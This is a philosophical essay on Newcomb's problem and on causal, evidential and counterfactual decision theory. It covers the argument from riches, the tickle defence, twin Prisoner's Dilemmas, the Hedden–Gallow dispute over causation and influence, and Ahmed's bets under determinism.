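A simple argument for one-boxing is that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on a book by the evidentialist Arif Ahmed, Schwarz notes that this is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at length.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes two versions of an argument for one-boxing. The first has two premises: that one-boxing has the higher expected return, and that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. But "expected return" here is just evidential expected utility, so the argument assumes its conclusion. The second version is better, and is an inference to the best explanation. Evidentialists do better than causalists in Newcomb's problem, and on this view the best explanation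 is that evidential decision theory gives better advice.

*Why Ain'cha Rich?* gives the standard reply, which Lewis took from Gibbard and Harper. Two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. The predictor had reserved the million for people he expected to be irrational. If someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards the irrationality he predicts, irrational people will be rich.

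Lewis wanted this last claim to be common ground and was disappointed to find that it wasn't. Suppose the predictor adopts a new policy of leaving the million only if he expects the agent to make whichever choice is irrational *by the evidential rule*. Let $a$ be her credence that the million is there if she takes one box, and $b$ her credence that it is there if she takes both. If one-boxing is irrational, then $a<b+0.001$. But the predictor then rewards one-boxers, so $a$ is close to 1 and $b$ is close to 0, which contradicts the inequality. If two-boxing is irrational, then $a>b+0.001$. But he then rewards two-boxers, so $a$ is close to 0 and $b$ is close to 1, which is again a contradiction. If the two choices tie, he never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and they don't tie. The policy is therefore impossible. An evidentialist can never expect, when she chooses,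 that the irrational option will make her richer, because expecting it would make that option rational for her. Lewis concluded that the two sides were at a standoff.

Wells develops the reply with a case called Bluecomb. An observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. A blue-eyed agent who takes one box every month averages far more money than a green-eyed agent who takes both, even though he gives up $1,000 each time. He is richer because he has better opportunities, not because he makes better decisions. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to look for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells argues that this property plays the same role as blue eyes, since people who have it are much more likely to find a full box than people who lack it.

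The analogy shows that wealth can be a bad test of rationality. But a blue-eyed agent who knows the colour of his eyes learns nothing about the box from his choice, so under evidential decision theory he should also take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box, and evidentialists think this matters to what the agent should choose.

Ahmed challenges the opportunity reply using Harry Frankfurt's examples about free will. In these, a man acts for his own reasons, but a bystander would have made him act that way if he had shown any sign of deciding otherwise. Many philosophers say the man had no opportunity to act otherwise. Ahmed argues that they can't also defend two-boxing by appealing to opportunities, because we can interpret Frankfurt's examples as Newcomb problems. A two-boxer can avoid this by saying that the man did have some opportunity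 to act otherwise. *Richness and rationality* (2018), by Adam Bales, seems right to agree with Lewis that the argument from riches doesn't settle the debate.

### The act and the disposition

Two-boxers can also agree that it pays to be the sort of person who takes one box, as in Sjölander's calculation for a policy-maker. If an agent hears about the problem before the predictor examines her, she can still influence his forecast. Under causal decision theory, she should then make herself into a one-boxer if she can, but once he has filled the boxes, she should take both.

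The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes whether an agent prepared well from whether her choice is rational. An agent who takes both boxes may have prepared badly, but taking both is rational given the situation she is now in. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay that favors one-boxing, the two-boxer argues similarly that it is too late to change his disposition.

Does a disposition that is rational to acquire make the acts it leads to rational? *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues that it doesn't. Suppose a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. It would be in your interest to become less rational, but your muddled decisions afterwards would still be muddled. This is a good counterexample to the general principle. It is less clear that it tells against one-boxing, since the demon rewards bad reasoning as such,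 while Newcomb's predictor rewards a choice and doesn't care how the agent arrives at it. A one-boxer can say that an agent who sees this and takes one box has reasoned perfectly well. (Some theories go further and have her choose a policy instead of a single act.)

### A game with equal opportunities

If the trouble with the argument from riches is that the two groups face different opportunities, we can look for a case where their opportunities are the same. Wells, a causalist, thinks he has found one in which evidentialists do worse.

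A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent has to take the box, and she can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying gets her nothing extra. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay, and then sets a light as follows:

| | Predicts that she takes it for free | Predicts that she pays |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | Light on | Tosses a coin |
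| Box contains the bill | Tosses a coin | Light off |

She can look at the light before deciding whether to pay for the box. Deciding without looking costs her $2,000.

Suppose she thinks the predictor is infallible and sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, he must have predicted it, so the box must contain the cheque and she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, the probability of the cheque is 2/3, and she gains about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, the probability of the cheque is 1/3 if she pays and zero if she doesn't, so she loses about $3,667 on average by paying and $4,000 by taking the box for free. Under the evidential rule, she should pay in both cases. Paying $3,000 raises her probability of the cheque by a third, and because the cheque is worth $10,000 more to her than the bill, that increase is worth about $3,333.

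Before she looks, her choice is no evidence about the contents, because a coin determined them. So she wants to take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average, rather than pay for it, which loses $2,000. But she foresees that she will pay if she looks at the light. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that the two still choose differently if they believe the predictor is 99 per cent accurate.

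An evidentialist might say that she loses only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that causalists can't commit in advance either, and they do better. This is a fair answer, since an inability both groups share can't explain why one does better.

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells had not described a decision problem in which his main claim is true. According to Ahmed, the example yields four different problems, and evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in all of them. He adds his own case, in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up poorer.

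Causalists also have a reason to be careful with Wells's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends them against some of Ahmed's earlier objections on the grounds that rationality applies to single choices, and that a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. An evidentialist can use the same defence here, because she makes each of her two choices by her own rule. Causalists also predictably lose money in some sequences, so if such losses count against a theory, they count against causal as well as evidential decision theory.

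### Paying to avoid information

The evidentialist's fee in Wells's game is odd whether or not it makes her poorer, because she is paying to avoid learning something relevant to her choice. In Wells's simpler example, *Viewcomb*, the agent can look inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. If she looks, she will follow the evidential rule and take both boxes whatever she sees, since her choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Looking is therefore evidence that she will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty. With a 90 per cent accurate predictor, she expects $900,000 from taking one box without looking and $101,000 from looking, so she will pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed.

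I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information is never worth avoiding in ordinary decision problems. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of the propositions $E_1, E_2, \dots$, and write $V(A\mid E_j)$ for the causal value of $A$ after she learns $E_j$. For any act $A$,

$$V(A)=\sum_j P(E_j)\,V(A\mid E_j)\;\le\;\sum_j P(E_j)\,\max_B V(B\mid E_j).$$

The left side is the value of choosing $A$ now. The right side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act given what she learns. The inequality holds because she uses the same weights $P(E_j)$ for every act. The proof fails for the evidential rule because its weights, $P(E_j\mid A)$, vary with the act.

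According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nielsen (2024) shows that causal decision theory is the only theory that respects the value of information. This is a strong argument for the theory to anyone who thinks it irrational to pay to remain ignorant of relevant facts. An evidentialist may answer that her ignorance is profitable in Viewcomb, and Wells agrees that she will end up richer than a causalist. But someone who looks in the opaque box and then takes only that box, even when it is empty, will be richer still on average, and evidentialists and causalists agree that this choice is irrational. An evidentialist who defends paying the fee by pointing to her profits has to explain why that person's profits don't justify his choice too.

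### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists think that their theory recommends taking both boxes anyway. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction, so once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Her knowledge *screens off* the choice, just as seeing a storm on the radar makes a falling barometer uninformative. This is the *tickle defence*, named after the urge to smoke that can reveal the lesion to an agent before she acts.

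How completely must she know her own motives for this to work? Let $T$ be everything she has learned about them, and let

$$\delta=P(\text{full}\mid \text{one box}\;\&\;T)-P(\text{full}\mid \text{both boxes}\;\&\;T).$$

By the evidential rule, one-boxing is then better than two-boxing by

$$1{,}000{,}000\,\delta-1{,}000.$$

If the predictor looked only at her initial inclination, and she has noticed what it is, $\delta$ is zero and she should take both boxes. If he is also slightly better than chance at telling who will abandon their inclination, so that $\delta$ is 0.02, one-boxing is ahead by $19,000. The defence succeeds only if self-knowledge reduces $\delta$ to 0.001 or less. The corresponding condition is easier to meet in the smoking case, with the utilities used earlier of 10 for smoking and −100 for cancer. The agent should smoke as long as the remaining correlation raises her probability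 of cancer by less than 10 percentage points.

Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't act on them, and that decision theory should advise these agents too. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes such an agent, a program that uses its utility function to calculate what to do but has no beliefs about what that function is, and can only infer it from its own behaviour. The post concedes that this is a bad design, but suggests that people are somewhat similarly ignorant about their values.

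Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know exactly what she believes and wants and still be unsure how she will get from there to a decision. She may doubt, for example, that she maximises expected utility. She then learns from her choice something new about how she decides, which the predictor may already have known. Eells responded with a version of his argument in which the agent keeps updating her beliefs as she deliberates. Simon Huttegger developed this approach in 2023 and notes that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does, as Newcomb's predictor seems to.

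Richard Jeffrey similarly proposed that the agent evaluate each act on the assumption that she has finally *decided* on one of them. Suppose she has decided to take one box, and is 99 per cent confident that it is full. Carrying out the decision is worth $990,000, but taking both boxes after all would be worth $991,000. If she has decided to take both, she does best to carry that out, so two-boxing is the only decision that passes Jeffrey's test. But this does not work if the predictor can foresee last-second changes of mind as well as decisions, because then, even after she has decided on one box, reaching for the other is a sign that the first is empty.

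José Luis Bermúdez instead concludes from such reasoning that there are no real Newcomb problems. He counts a choice as a Newcomb problem only if the two theories disagree about it, and he thinks that in realistic cases an agent can learn enough beforehand that the theories will agree. Sobel objects that even where the tickle defence gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason. If an agent should take both boxes because her choice can't affect what is in them, it shouldn't matter how well she knows herself.

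### The twins' dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Suppose each can take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves the $1,000 alone:

| | The other leaves it | The other takes it |
|---|---|---|
| You leave it | $1,000,000 | $0 |
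| You take it | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A prisoner's dilemma can have the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. If the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike, each one's choice is strong evidence about the other's, though neither influences the other. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis all noticed that each player then faces a Newcomb problem. The evidential rule recommends cooperating, while causal decision theory recommends defecting, which here means taking the $1,000.

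The problem requires only two sufficiently similar people, not an exotic predictor. Suppose that each person gives up $c$ by cooperating and the other gains $b$, and that your cooperating raises by $\delta$ your credence that she cooperates. Under the evidential rule, you should cooperate if $b\delta>c$. With the payoffs above, a $\delta$ of just over 0.001 is enough. If $b$ is only three times $c$, $\delta$ must be more than a third, which is a lot to expect of two strangers.

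The tickle defence fails if the twins really are alike, because each notices the same leanings as the other and responds to them in the same way. A twin who leans towards cooperating and then changes her mind should expect the other to have changed hers too. Her final choice is therefore still evidence of what the other will do, and under the evidential rule she should still cooperate. Someone who thinks she can rely on her twin in this way should probably be an evidentialist. A two-boxer will reply that a twin who cooperates would have cooperated anyway, so defecting still gains an extra $1,000.

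In *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, another review of the 2018 collection, Spencer suggests that realistic Newcomb problems may also arise in monetary policy and elections. A person's decision to vote is evidence that people like her are voting too, although her own vote will almost certainly make no difference.

### Predictors that could exist

Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem science fiction, and Bermúdez has challenged causalists to describe a genuine case in full. Neal, a statistician, takes up the challenge. The predictor only has to be accurate enough for causal and evidential decision theory to disagree, which doesn't require near perfection. Neal argues that present-day methods could predict that well by using ordinary statistical patterns in what people choose.

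Neal gives the participants plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since anything they thought earlier might have influenced his forecast. Neal also requires that, given what a participant chooses, nothing else she knows, including her initial inclination, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. This excludes the tickle defence, because a participant who could learn enough about her motives to make her choice uninformative wouldn't be facing Newcomb's problem in Neal's sense.

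Neal thinks that once we have such a mechanism in mind, it is clear the participant should take both boxes. To make this more persuasive, he introduces an "impersonal" version of the problem in which causal reasoning is supposed to be closer to everyday decisions. He thinks voting and the Prisoner's Dilemma resemble this version, and that the causal answer is correct for them too.

He argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation will be conscious too, and a participant can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely, and she cares how much the real person wins. If she is the simulation, her choosing one box *causes* the predictor to put the million in. Under causal decision theory, she should therefore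 choose one box, because that has an even chance of producing $1,000,000, while choosing both has an even chance of producing an extra $1,000.

This would explain why one-boxing seems so attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, without supporting evidential decision theory. The explanation requires that simulation is the only way to achieve such accuracy and that a simulated participant is conscious, and a one-boxer can dispute both. Neal's argument about ordinary predictors also does not affect the evidentialist's main reply. She can grant that the problem could really arise, do the same calculation as before, and take one box.

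### When doing nothing is best

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, claims that evidential decision theory can't properly represent situations in which the best act has no influence on the outcome the agent wants. His argument involves neither predictors nor twins.

Suppose a patient will probably recover if she leaves her illness alone, and the only available drug would make recovery less likely. It is natural to say that doing nothing has no influence on her recovery, and that it is the best thing to do. An evidentialist could try to express the lack of influence by saying that doing nothing leaves the probability of recovery unchanged, so that $P(R\mid N)=P(R)$. But the probability of recovery is an average over what she might do:

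$$P(R)=P(N)\,P(R\mid N)+P(D)\,P(R\mid D).$$

If $P(R\mid N)$ equals this average and she has some credence that she will take the drug, then $P(R\mid D)$ must equal it too. So if doing nothing is irrelevant to recovery in this sense, it can't be better than taking the drug. Conditioning on a common cause, as the tickle defence does, doesn't help, because the example doesn't depend on one.

The evidential rule still gives the patient the right advice. If her probability of recovery is 0.9 conditional on doing nothing and 0.5 conditional on taking the drug, the rule recommends doing nothing. Vassend accepts that his argument concerns inferences more than verdicts. He thinks that a full theory of rational action should explain *why* an act is best, and that people often reason from causal facts because they have no precise probabilities. Evidentialists can admit that they cannot say doing nothing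 lacks influence, since they never claimed to need the notion of influence. To choose well, the patient only has to think recovery more likely if she does nothing than if she takes the drug, and she can think that without precise probabilities.

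## Causing an outcome and making a difference to it

An act can cause an outcome without making a difference to whether it comes about. This makes "causal decision theory" seem an odd name for a theory on which agents consider what would happen if they acted. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that the name properly belongs to a different theory. Gallow quotes his thesis that counterfactual decision theory is "importantly different from, and superior to, causal decision theory, properly so-called". Hedden prefers Gibbard and Harper's theory, and the only properly causal theories he cites are Lewis's and Skyrms's. He argues from three cases: an outcome that will come about anyway, an act that the agent values for itself, and a bet under determinism.

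### The window that will break anyway

You want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it if you do nothing. You can only throw your own rock or do nothing. If you throw, your rock will knock the other one aside and break the window. A broken window is worth 10 to you, and the effort of throwing subtracts 1 from that. By the counterfactual rule, throwing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and doing nothing is worth 10, so you shouldn't throw.

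Yet your throw would cause the window to break, and doing nothing would not. Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Intuitive Causal Decision Theory*, writes out a rule that credits an act only with what it causes:

$$V_{\text{effects}}(A)=\sum_O P(A\text{ causes }O)\,U(A\,\&\,O).$$

By this rule, throwing is still worth 9, but doing nothing is worth 0, because it doesn't cause the breaking. The rule therefore recommends making an effort to get something you were going to get anyway.

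The effects rule's advice also depends on details you don't care about. Suppose the other person hasn't thrown yet, and will do so only if you signal that you won't. The window is still certain to break, but now your signal would cause his throw, which would cause the breaking. By the effects rule, not throwing is now worth 10, so you should leave the throw to him.

Céspedes also describes a case in which following the rule makes the desired outcome less likely. Suppose you hit the window 20 per cent of the time and the other person hits it 95 per cent of the time, but he won't throw if you do. If we don't count omissions as causes, throwing is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Under the counterfactual rule, throwing is still worth 1, but doing nothing is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

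Céspedes still sees some reason to throw when effort doesn't matter, because two throws make a broken window more certain than one. That is a good reason, but the counterfactual rule already accounts for it. Suppose the two rocks can't collide and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing. Your throw raises the probability of a broken window from 0.9 to 0.99, which is worth 0.9 units. Throwing is worthwhile if the disutility of the effort is less than that, but here it is 1 unit. Céspedes also suggests that an agent who is otherwise indifferent could break the tie by choosing the act that would cause what she wants. Perhaps she could, but that wouldn't justify accepting a loss of utility to be the cause.

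Hedden agrees that you shouldn't throw and accepts that every existing version of causal decision theory implies this. But he objects that this verdict departs from the theory's "guiding thought" that we should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

### Actual causation and causal influence

Gallow replies that this was never the guiding thought, drawing on a 2013 article in which Christopher Hitchcock distinguished *actual causation* from the relation that causal decision theory uses. Actual causation relates a particular event to the particular events that brought it about. Gallow calls the other relation *causal influence*, and it holds when how one thing turns out makes a difference to how another does.

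English marks the distinction fairly well. We say that one event *caused* another, but that *whether* or *how* one thing happens *affects* whether or how another does, as when whether we catch the bus affects when we arrive. Your throw would cause the window to break, but whether you throw doesn't affect whether it breaks. Gallow connects actual causation with responsibility and influence with control. If you throw, you will owe the owner a new window, even though you had no control over whether it broke.

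Lewis had distinguished causing an outcome from making a difference to it in his 1973 article "Causation". He allowed that one event can cause another through an intermediate event even if the second would have occurred without the first. In the present case, your rock knocks the other one off course on its way to the window. If your rock had then vanished, the window would have survived. So the breaking depends on the last part of your rock's flight, which depends on your throw. Lewis counts the throw as a cause because this chain connects it to the breaking, even though the window would have broken without it.

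The explanation requires a counterfactual that doesn't backtrack. If your rock hadn't been near the window at the end, it would somehow have disappeared after deflecting the other one. As in the case of Jim and Jack, Lewis rejects the backtracking reasoning, on which you would never have thrown your rock and the other one would have hit.

According to Céspedes, Hitchcock also described actual causation as retrospective and the relation used in decisions as prospective. Céspedes doubts that this difference is important, since anyone deliberating already assumes that her acts lie in the future. He is right that time doesn't distinguish the two relations. Before you throw, you can judge that your throw would cause the breaking. But that judgment concerns how the window would break in a single history. To choose between throwing and not throwing, you need to compare two histories, and influence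 provides that comparison.

Hitchcock thinks theorists of causation have often concentrated on the wrong relation. UC Irvine's *What does Philosophy Need from a Theory of Causation?* (2017) summarises his view that the focus on actual causation is poorly suited to many of the concepts philosophers hope to explain, including rational decision and moral responsibility. The window example supports his view about decisions, but it gives less support to his view about responsibility, since we need to know whose rock broke the window to know who should pay.

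### An act valued for itself

Hedden's second objection concerns acts that are part of what the agent wants. You have an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. The cook has already made either cake or jello for dessert. You care only about the walk, which is worth 2, and the cake, which is worth 2 more than the jello. You think cake and jello are equally likely.

The walk wouldn't cause you to get cake, and it wouldn't cause itself. Both options therefore score 0 by the effects rule, which means you have no reason to go for the walk you want. Hedden suggests that causal decision theory has the same flaw, because no act causally influences itself. His own theory avoids it, since it is trivially true that if you went for a walk, you would go for a walk.

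Gallow shows that Lewis's theory avoids it too. There are two dependency hypotheses, that you will get cake whatever you do and that you will get jello whatever you do. Lewis's formula gives

$$V_{\text{Lewis}}(\text{walk})=0.5\times4+0.5\times2=3$$

$$V_{\text{Lewis}}(\text{home})=0.5\times2+0.5\times0=1.$$

The walk counts because the formula uses the value of the act *together with* each hypothesis. Skyrms's formula also includes the act in the utility.

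Hedden gives another argument for his conclusion. He takes dependency hypotheses to describe everything that doesn't depend causally on your present acts. Since your act doesn't depend causally on itself, such a hypothesis could include the fact that you stay at home. It would then contradict your going for a walk, and Lewis's formula would assign the walk no value at all.

But neither Lewis nor Skyrms defined the hypotheses that way. Skyrms's hypotheses describe factors outside your influence, so they don't include which act you choose. Lewis's describe how the things you care about depend on your acts, and he required each hypothesis to be compatible with every option. Hedden does have a smaller point about Lewis's wording, which seems to assume that you never care about the acts themselves. Gallow concedes this, but the formula still works.

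### What the founders wrote

Gallow's reply is partly historical, so it should fit what the founders of causal decision theory said. Some of their sentences fit badly because they sound like the effects rule. Skyrms opened a 1982 discussion by saying that "practical reason should evaluate actions in terms of their causal consequences". Lewis remarked in the first sentence of his 1981 article that the standard theory does without the idea that the best act is the one the agent believes "will most tend to cause good results".

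Gallow considers these slips, and he can point to many passages about influence. Later in the same paragraph, Lewis criticises the standard theory for seeking good news about "matters which you have no control over". Further on, he describes a hypothesis about how his cat Bruce's purring depends on what he does, and says that loud and soft purring are within his influence if the hypothesis is true. Skyrms wrote in 1984 that we deliberate about factors our actions may affect, a view he attributed to Aristotle.

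Gallow explains the slips by saying that philosophers had not yet carefully distinguished the two relations, and that the loose wording does no harm in normal cases, where an agent controls all the effects of her choice. Only the second explanation fits Lewis, who had distinguished causation from causal dependence eight years earlier. Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas are better evidence of what they meant than their prose, and neither formula contains a term for the probability that an act *causes* an outcome.

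Gibbard and Harper used the phrase "causal consequence", but in an unusual sense. According to Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, they suggested that $B$ is a causal consequence of $A$ if $B$ would hold if the agent did $A$ but not under some alternative. By this definition, the breaking of the window isn't a consequence of your throw, because the window would also break if you did nothing. This is a poor analysis of causation, since it makes every act a consequence of itself. But it shows that talk of consequences in these early papers can be about influence.

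Sobel is harder to fit into Gallow's account. Schwarz reports that Sobel's expected utilities use a special conditional, "if $A$, then $B$", which is true in either of two circumstances:

- $B$ is true and would stay true if the agent did $A$.
- $B$ is false, but would come about as a *causal consequence* of the agent's doing $A$.

Even this conditional doesn't favor throwing the rock. The window is going to break, and would break whichever option you took, so its breaking adds the same value to both options.

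The causal clause causes a problem when the agent values something that her act doesn't cause. Schwarz imagines someone who cares about speaking the truth. Making a statement doesn't cause it to be true, so a rule that sums over outcomes with Sobel's conditional can leave out what this speaker cares about.

Sobel summed over whole histories, which seems to make matters worse. A history includes everything that happened before the act, and it is strange to call all of that a consequence of the act. If no complete history is ever a consequence of an act, an act's score counts only histories that might be actual and in which the agent performs it. Suppose she can take $1 or 50 cents and is 90 per cent confident that she will take the 50 cents. The dollar then scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and the 50 cents scores 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, so on this scoring she should take the smaller sum.

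Schwarz is sure that Sobel didn't intend this. He argues that the causal clause either changes nothing, in which case Sobel's theory is the same as Gibbard and Harper's, or makes the weights add up to less than 1, which pulls an act's expected utility towards 0. He suspects that Sobel thought the clause only identified one reading of ordinary counterfactuals. If so, Gallow's interpretation fits Sobel's intended theory but not his written definition.

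### How the theory got its name

Gibbard and Harper circulated their article as a discussion paper in January 1976. It begins with the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. Gallow says that the earliest versions of causal decision theory hardly mentioned causation and that later authors introduced the name. Lewis wanted a theory "more sensitive to causal distinctions". By 1986 Armendt had counted four versions, those of Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel.

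According to Gallow, the name "causal decision theory" was partly diplomatic. Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce wanted to include everyone who agreed that an agent should ignore what she can't influence, however they explained influence. Joyce allowed for explanations in terms of probabilities, objective chances or counterfactuals, though he preferred counterfactuals. The name "counterfactual decision theory" would have seemed to exclude some of these allies.

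Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, says the name "causal decision theory" reflects the idea that we must understand causation before we can understand rational decision. Price and Liu reverse that order and explain causation by what it would be rational to do. Counterfactuals are still central to the theory. On the classic theory, as McNamara (2024) describes it in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, you should choose an option that would have a good outcome if you chose it.

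### What Hedden and the causalists disagree about

Much of the dispute is therefore verbal. Hedden's preferred rule is the one Gibbard and Harper proposed. He says his only objection to Joyce is "terminological", namely that Joyce shouldn't call himself a *causal* decision theorist. Hedden is also inclined to believe in definite outcomes, and where these exist, Lewis's rule normally gives the same values as Hedden's.

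Hedden suggests two ways to adapt his theory in case some options have no definite outcome. The first keeps Lewis's formula but uses hypotheses that specify, as fully as possible, what would be true whatever the agent chose. Gallow shows that these hypotheses are at least as detailed as Lewis's, so this rule agrees with Skyrms's and Lewis's rules under the conditions that make those two agree. The second uses imaging, as Sobel and Joyce do. Causal decision theorists had already developed both methods.

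Lewis and Skyrms assume that an option can have definite chances even when it has no definite outcome. Hedden thinks that anyone who doubts the definite outcomes should doubt the definite chances too. This seems too sweeping. Someone can deny both that an untossed coin would have landed heads and that it would have landed tails, and still say that it would have had a 50 per cent chance of each, because the coin's shape and the way people toss coins settle those chances. But Hedden's doubt is reasonable about Joyce's future dentist, since nothing settles which child would be born.

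The disagreement can affect the advice. Take the woman who is only 80 per cent confident that her next child has a definite chance of becoming a dentist. If dependency hypotheses must specify what the chances would be, her credences in them add up to 0.8, and Lewis's formula has the same defect as Gibbard and Harper's did for the $100 bet. Lewis could avoid this by describing the hypotheses differently. Imaging gives her weights that add up to 1. On this point Hedden sides with Joyce against Lewis, so the disagreement doesn't divide counterfactual from causal decision theorists.

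The two theories could also differ if ordinary counterfactuals didn't match what the agent's choice influences. Gallow avoids this possibility by using *causal counterfactuals*, which by definition hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence, but this doesn't help an agent who is unsure what she can influence. Hedden uses counterfactuals in their ordinary English sense. If these sometimes implied that something outside the agent's influence would have been different had she chosen differently, his theory could give different advice from Skyrms's. This is most likely in his third case, a bet on whether the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together entail that the agent will take that bet.

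## Counterfactual choice when the laws are deterministic

Hedden's bet is hard to assess because, under determinism, nothing could have gone differently while the laws and the past stayed the same. Suppose an agent raises her hand. As in Lewis's comparison of the Nixon histories, a history in which she lowers it instead must either break the actual laws or differ from the actual history at every earlier time, back to the beginning of the universe. Anyone who says what would have happened if she had lowered her hand has to allow either a break in the laws or a different past.

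### A miracle or a different past

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, follows Cian Dorr in presenting the problem as four plausible claims that can't all be true:

1. If the agent had chosen differently, nothing would have broken the actual laws.
2. If she had chosen differently, the initial state of the universe would have been the same.
3. If she had chosen differently, something that is actually true would have been false.
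4. If two things would both have been so, then whatever follows from them together would have been so.

The actual laws and the initial state together entail every truth about the actual history, including what she chose. So by the first, second and fourth claims, all those truths would still have held if she had chosen differently, which contradicts the third. Denying the third claim does not help decision theory, because then nothing would depend on her choice and all her options would have the same expected utility.

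Lewis denies the first claim, since on his view the nearest history contains a small miracle. Dorr objects with the example of Frank, who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. In a public debate, Nancy argues that the law has isolated exceptions. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, there would have been an exception, and Frank's career would have rested on a mistake. McNamara agrees with Dorr that this sounds plainly false.

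Dorr denies the second claim instead. He thinks that if the agent had chosen differently, the past would have been much the same on a large scale but microscopically different all the way back. This keeps the laws intact, but makes the initial state of the universe depend on whether she raises her hand.

For most decisions, it doesn't matter whether a different choice would have required a miracle or a slightly different Big Bang. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home in the rain gets wet either way. But Arif Ahmed found bets for which it does matter.

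### The bet on the laws

Let $L$ be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception. An agent is almost certain of $L$ and knows that she can't influence whether it is true. She must take one of two bets:

| | $L$ is true | $L$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet for $L$ | $1 | $0 |
| Bet against $L$ | $0 | $1 |

She should obviously bet for $L$. But suppose she works out what each bet would pay using Lewis's small miracles. If $L$ is true and she bets for it, she wins $1. If she had bet against it, a miracle would have made $L$ false, and she would have won $1 that way too. Suppose her credence in $L$ is 0.99 and she thinks she is equally likely to take either bet:

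| What is actually so | Credence | Would betting for $L$ win? | Would betting against $L$ win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ is true and she bets for it | 0.495 | Yes | Yes |
| $L$ is true and she bets against it | 0.495 | No | No |
| $L$ is false | 0.01 | No | Yes |

Under Gibbard and Harper's rule, betting for $L$ is worth 0.495 and betting against it is worth 0.505. The difference equals her credence that $L$ is false, so she should bet against $L$ unless she is completely certain of it. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) gives a similar example, in which the theory requires an agent to deny Newtonian physics no matter how confident she is that it is true.

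With different prizes, the rule implies that even an agent who is certain of $L$ should bet against it. In Gallow's version, one bet pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is, and the other pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. If she takes the first bet, she gets $10 but would have got $11 from the second. If she takes the second, she gets $1 and would have got nothing from the first. The second bet is better by $1 whichever she takes.

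The argument has four premises: the agent is confident of $L$; she can't influence whether $L$ is true; if she had chosen differently, a miracle would have occurred; and an agent should bet on what she is confident of if she can't influence whether it is true. The third premise is the easiest to give up. If Dorr is right, $L$ would be true whichever bet she took, so betting for it is worth 0.99 and betting against it is worth 0.01.

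Dorr's view has trouble with a companion bet. Gallow keeps the same prizes but makes them depend on whether the universe began in a particular state $c$, and the agent is certain that it did. Dorr says that if she had chosen differently, the initial state would have been different. On his view, she should therefore bet against $c$, by the same calculation that made her bet against the laws. Lewis's view gives the right advice here because it holds the past fixed. According to Gallow, Dorr thinks that decisions like these are too strange for us to trust our judgments about them.

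### The bet on the past

Ahmed's other bet concerns a proposition $H$ about the state of the world at some time in the distant past. The agent is almost certain of $L$. She also knows that $H$ and $L$ together determine that she takes the first bet below, and that if $H$ is false, $L$ and the past determine that she takes the second.

| | $H$ is true | $H$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Short odds | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |
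| Long odds | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |

If she takes the short odds, $H$ is almost certainly true and she wins $1. If she takes the long odds, $H$ is almost certainly false and she loses $1. But the long odds are better by $9 in both columns. Writing $h$ for her credence in $H$,

$$V_{\text{count}}(\text{short})=h-10(1-h)=11h-10$$

$$V_{\text{count}}(\text{long})=10h-(1-h)=11h-1.$$

*Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed's draft on this bet, concludes that the theory prefers a bet the agent is certain to lose to one she is certain to win. His case depends on these premises:

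1. An agent can have a real choice even if the past and the laws determine what she does.
2. Her choice has no influence on the distant past, so causal decision theory keeps $H$ fixed when it compares her options.
3. If $H$ is fixed, the long odds are $9 better.
4. It is irrational to prefer an almost certain loss to an almost certain win.

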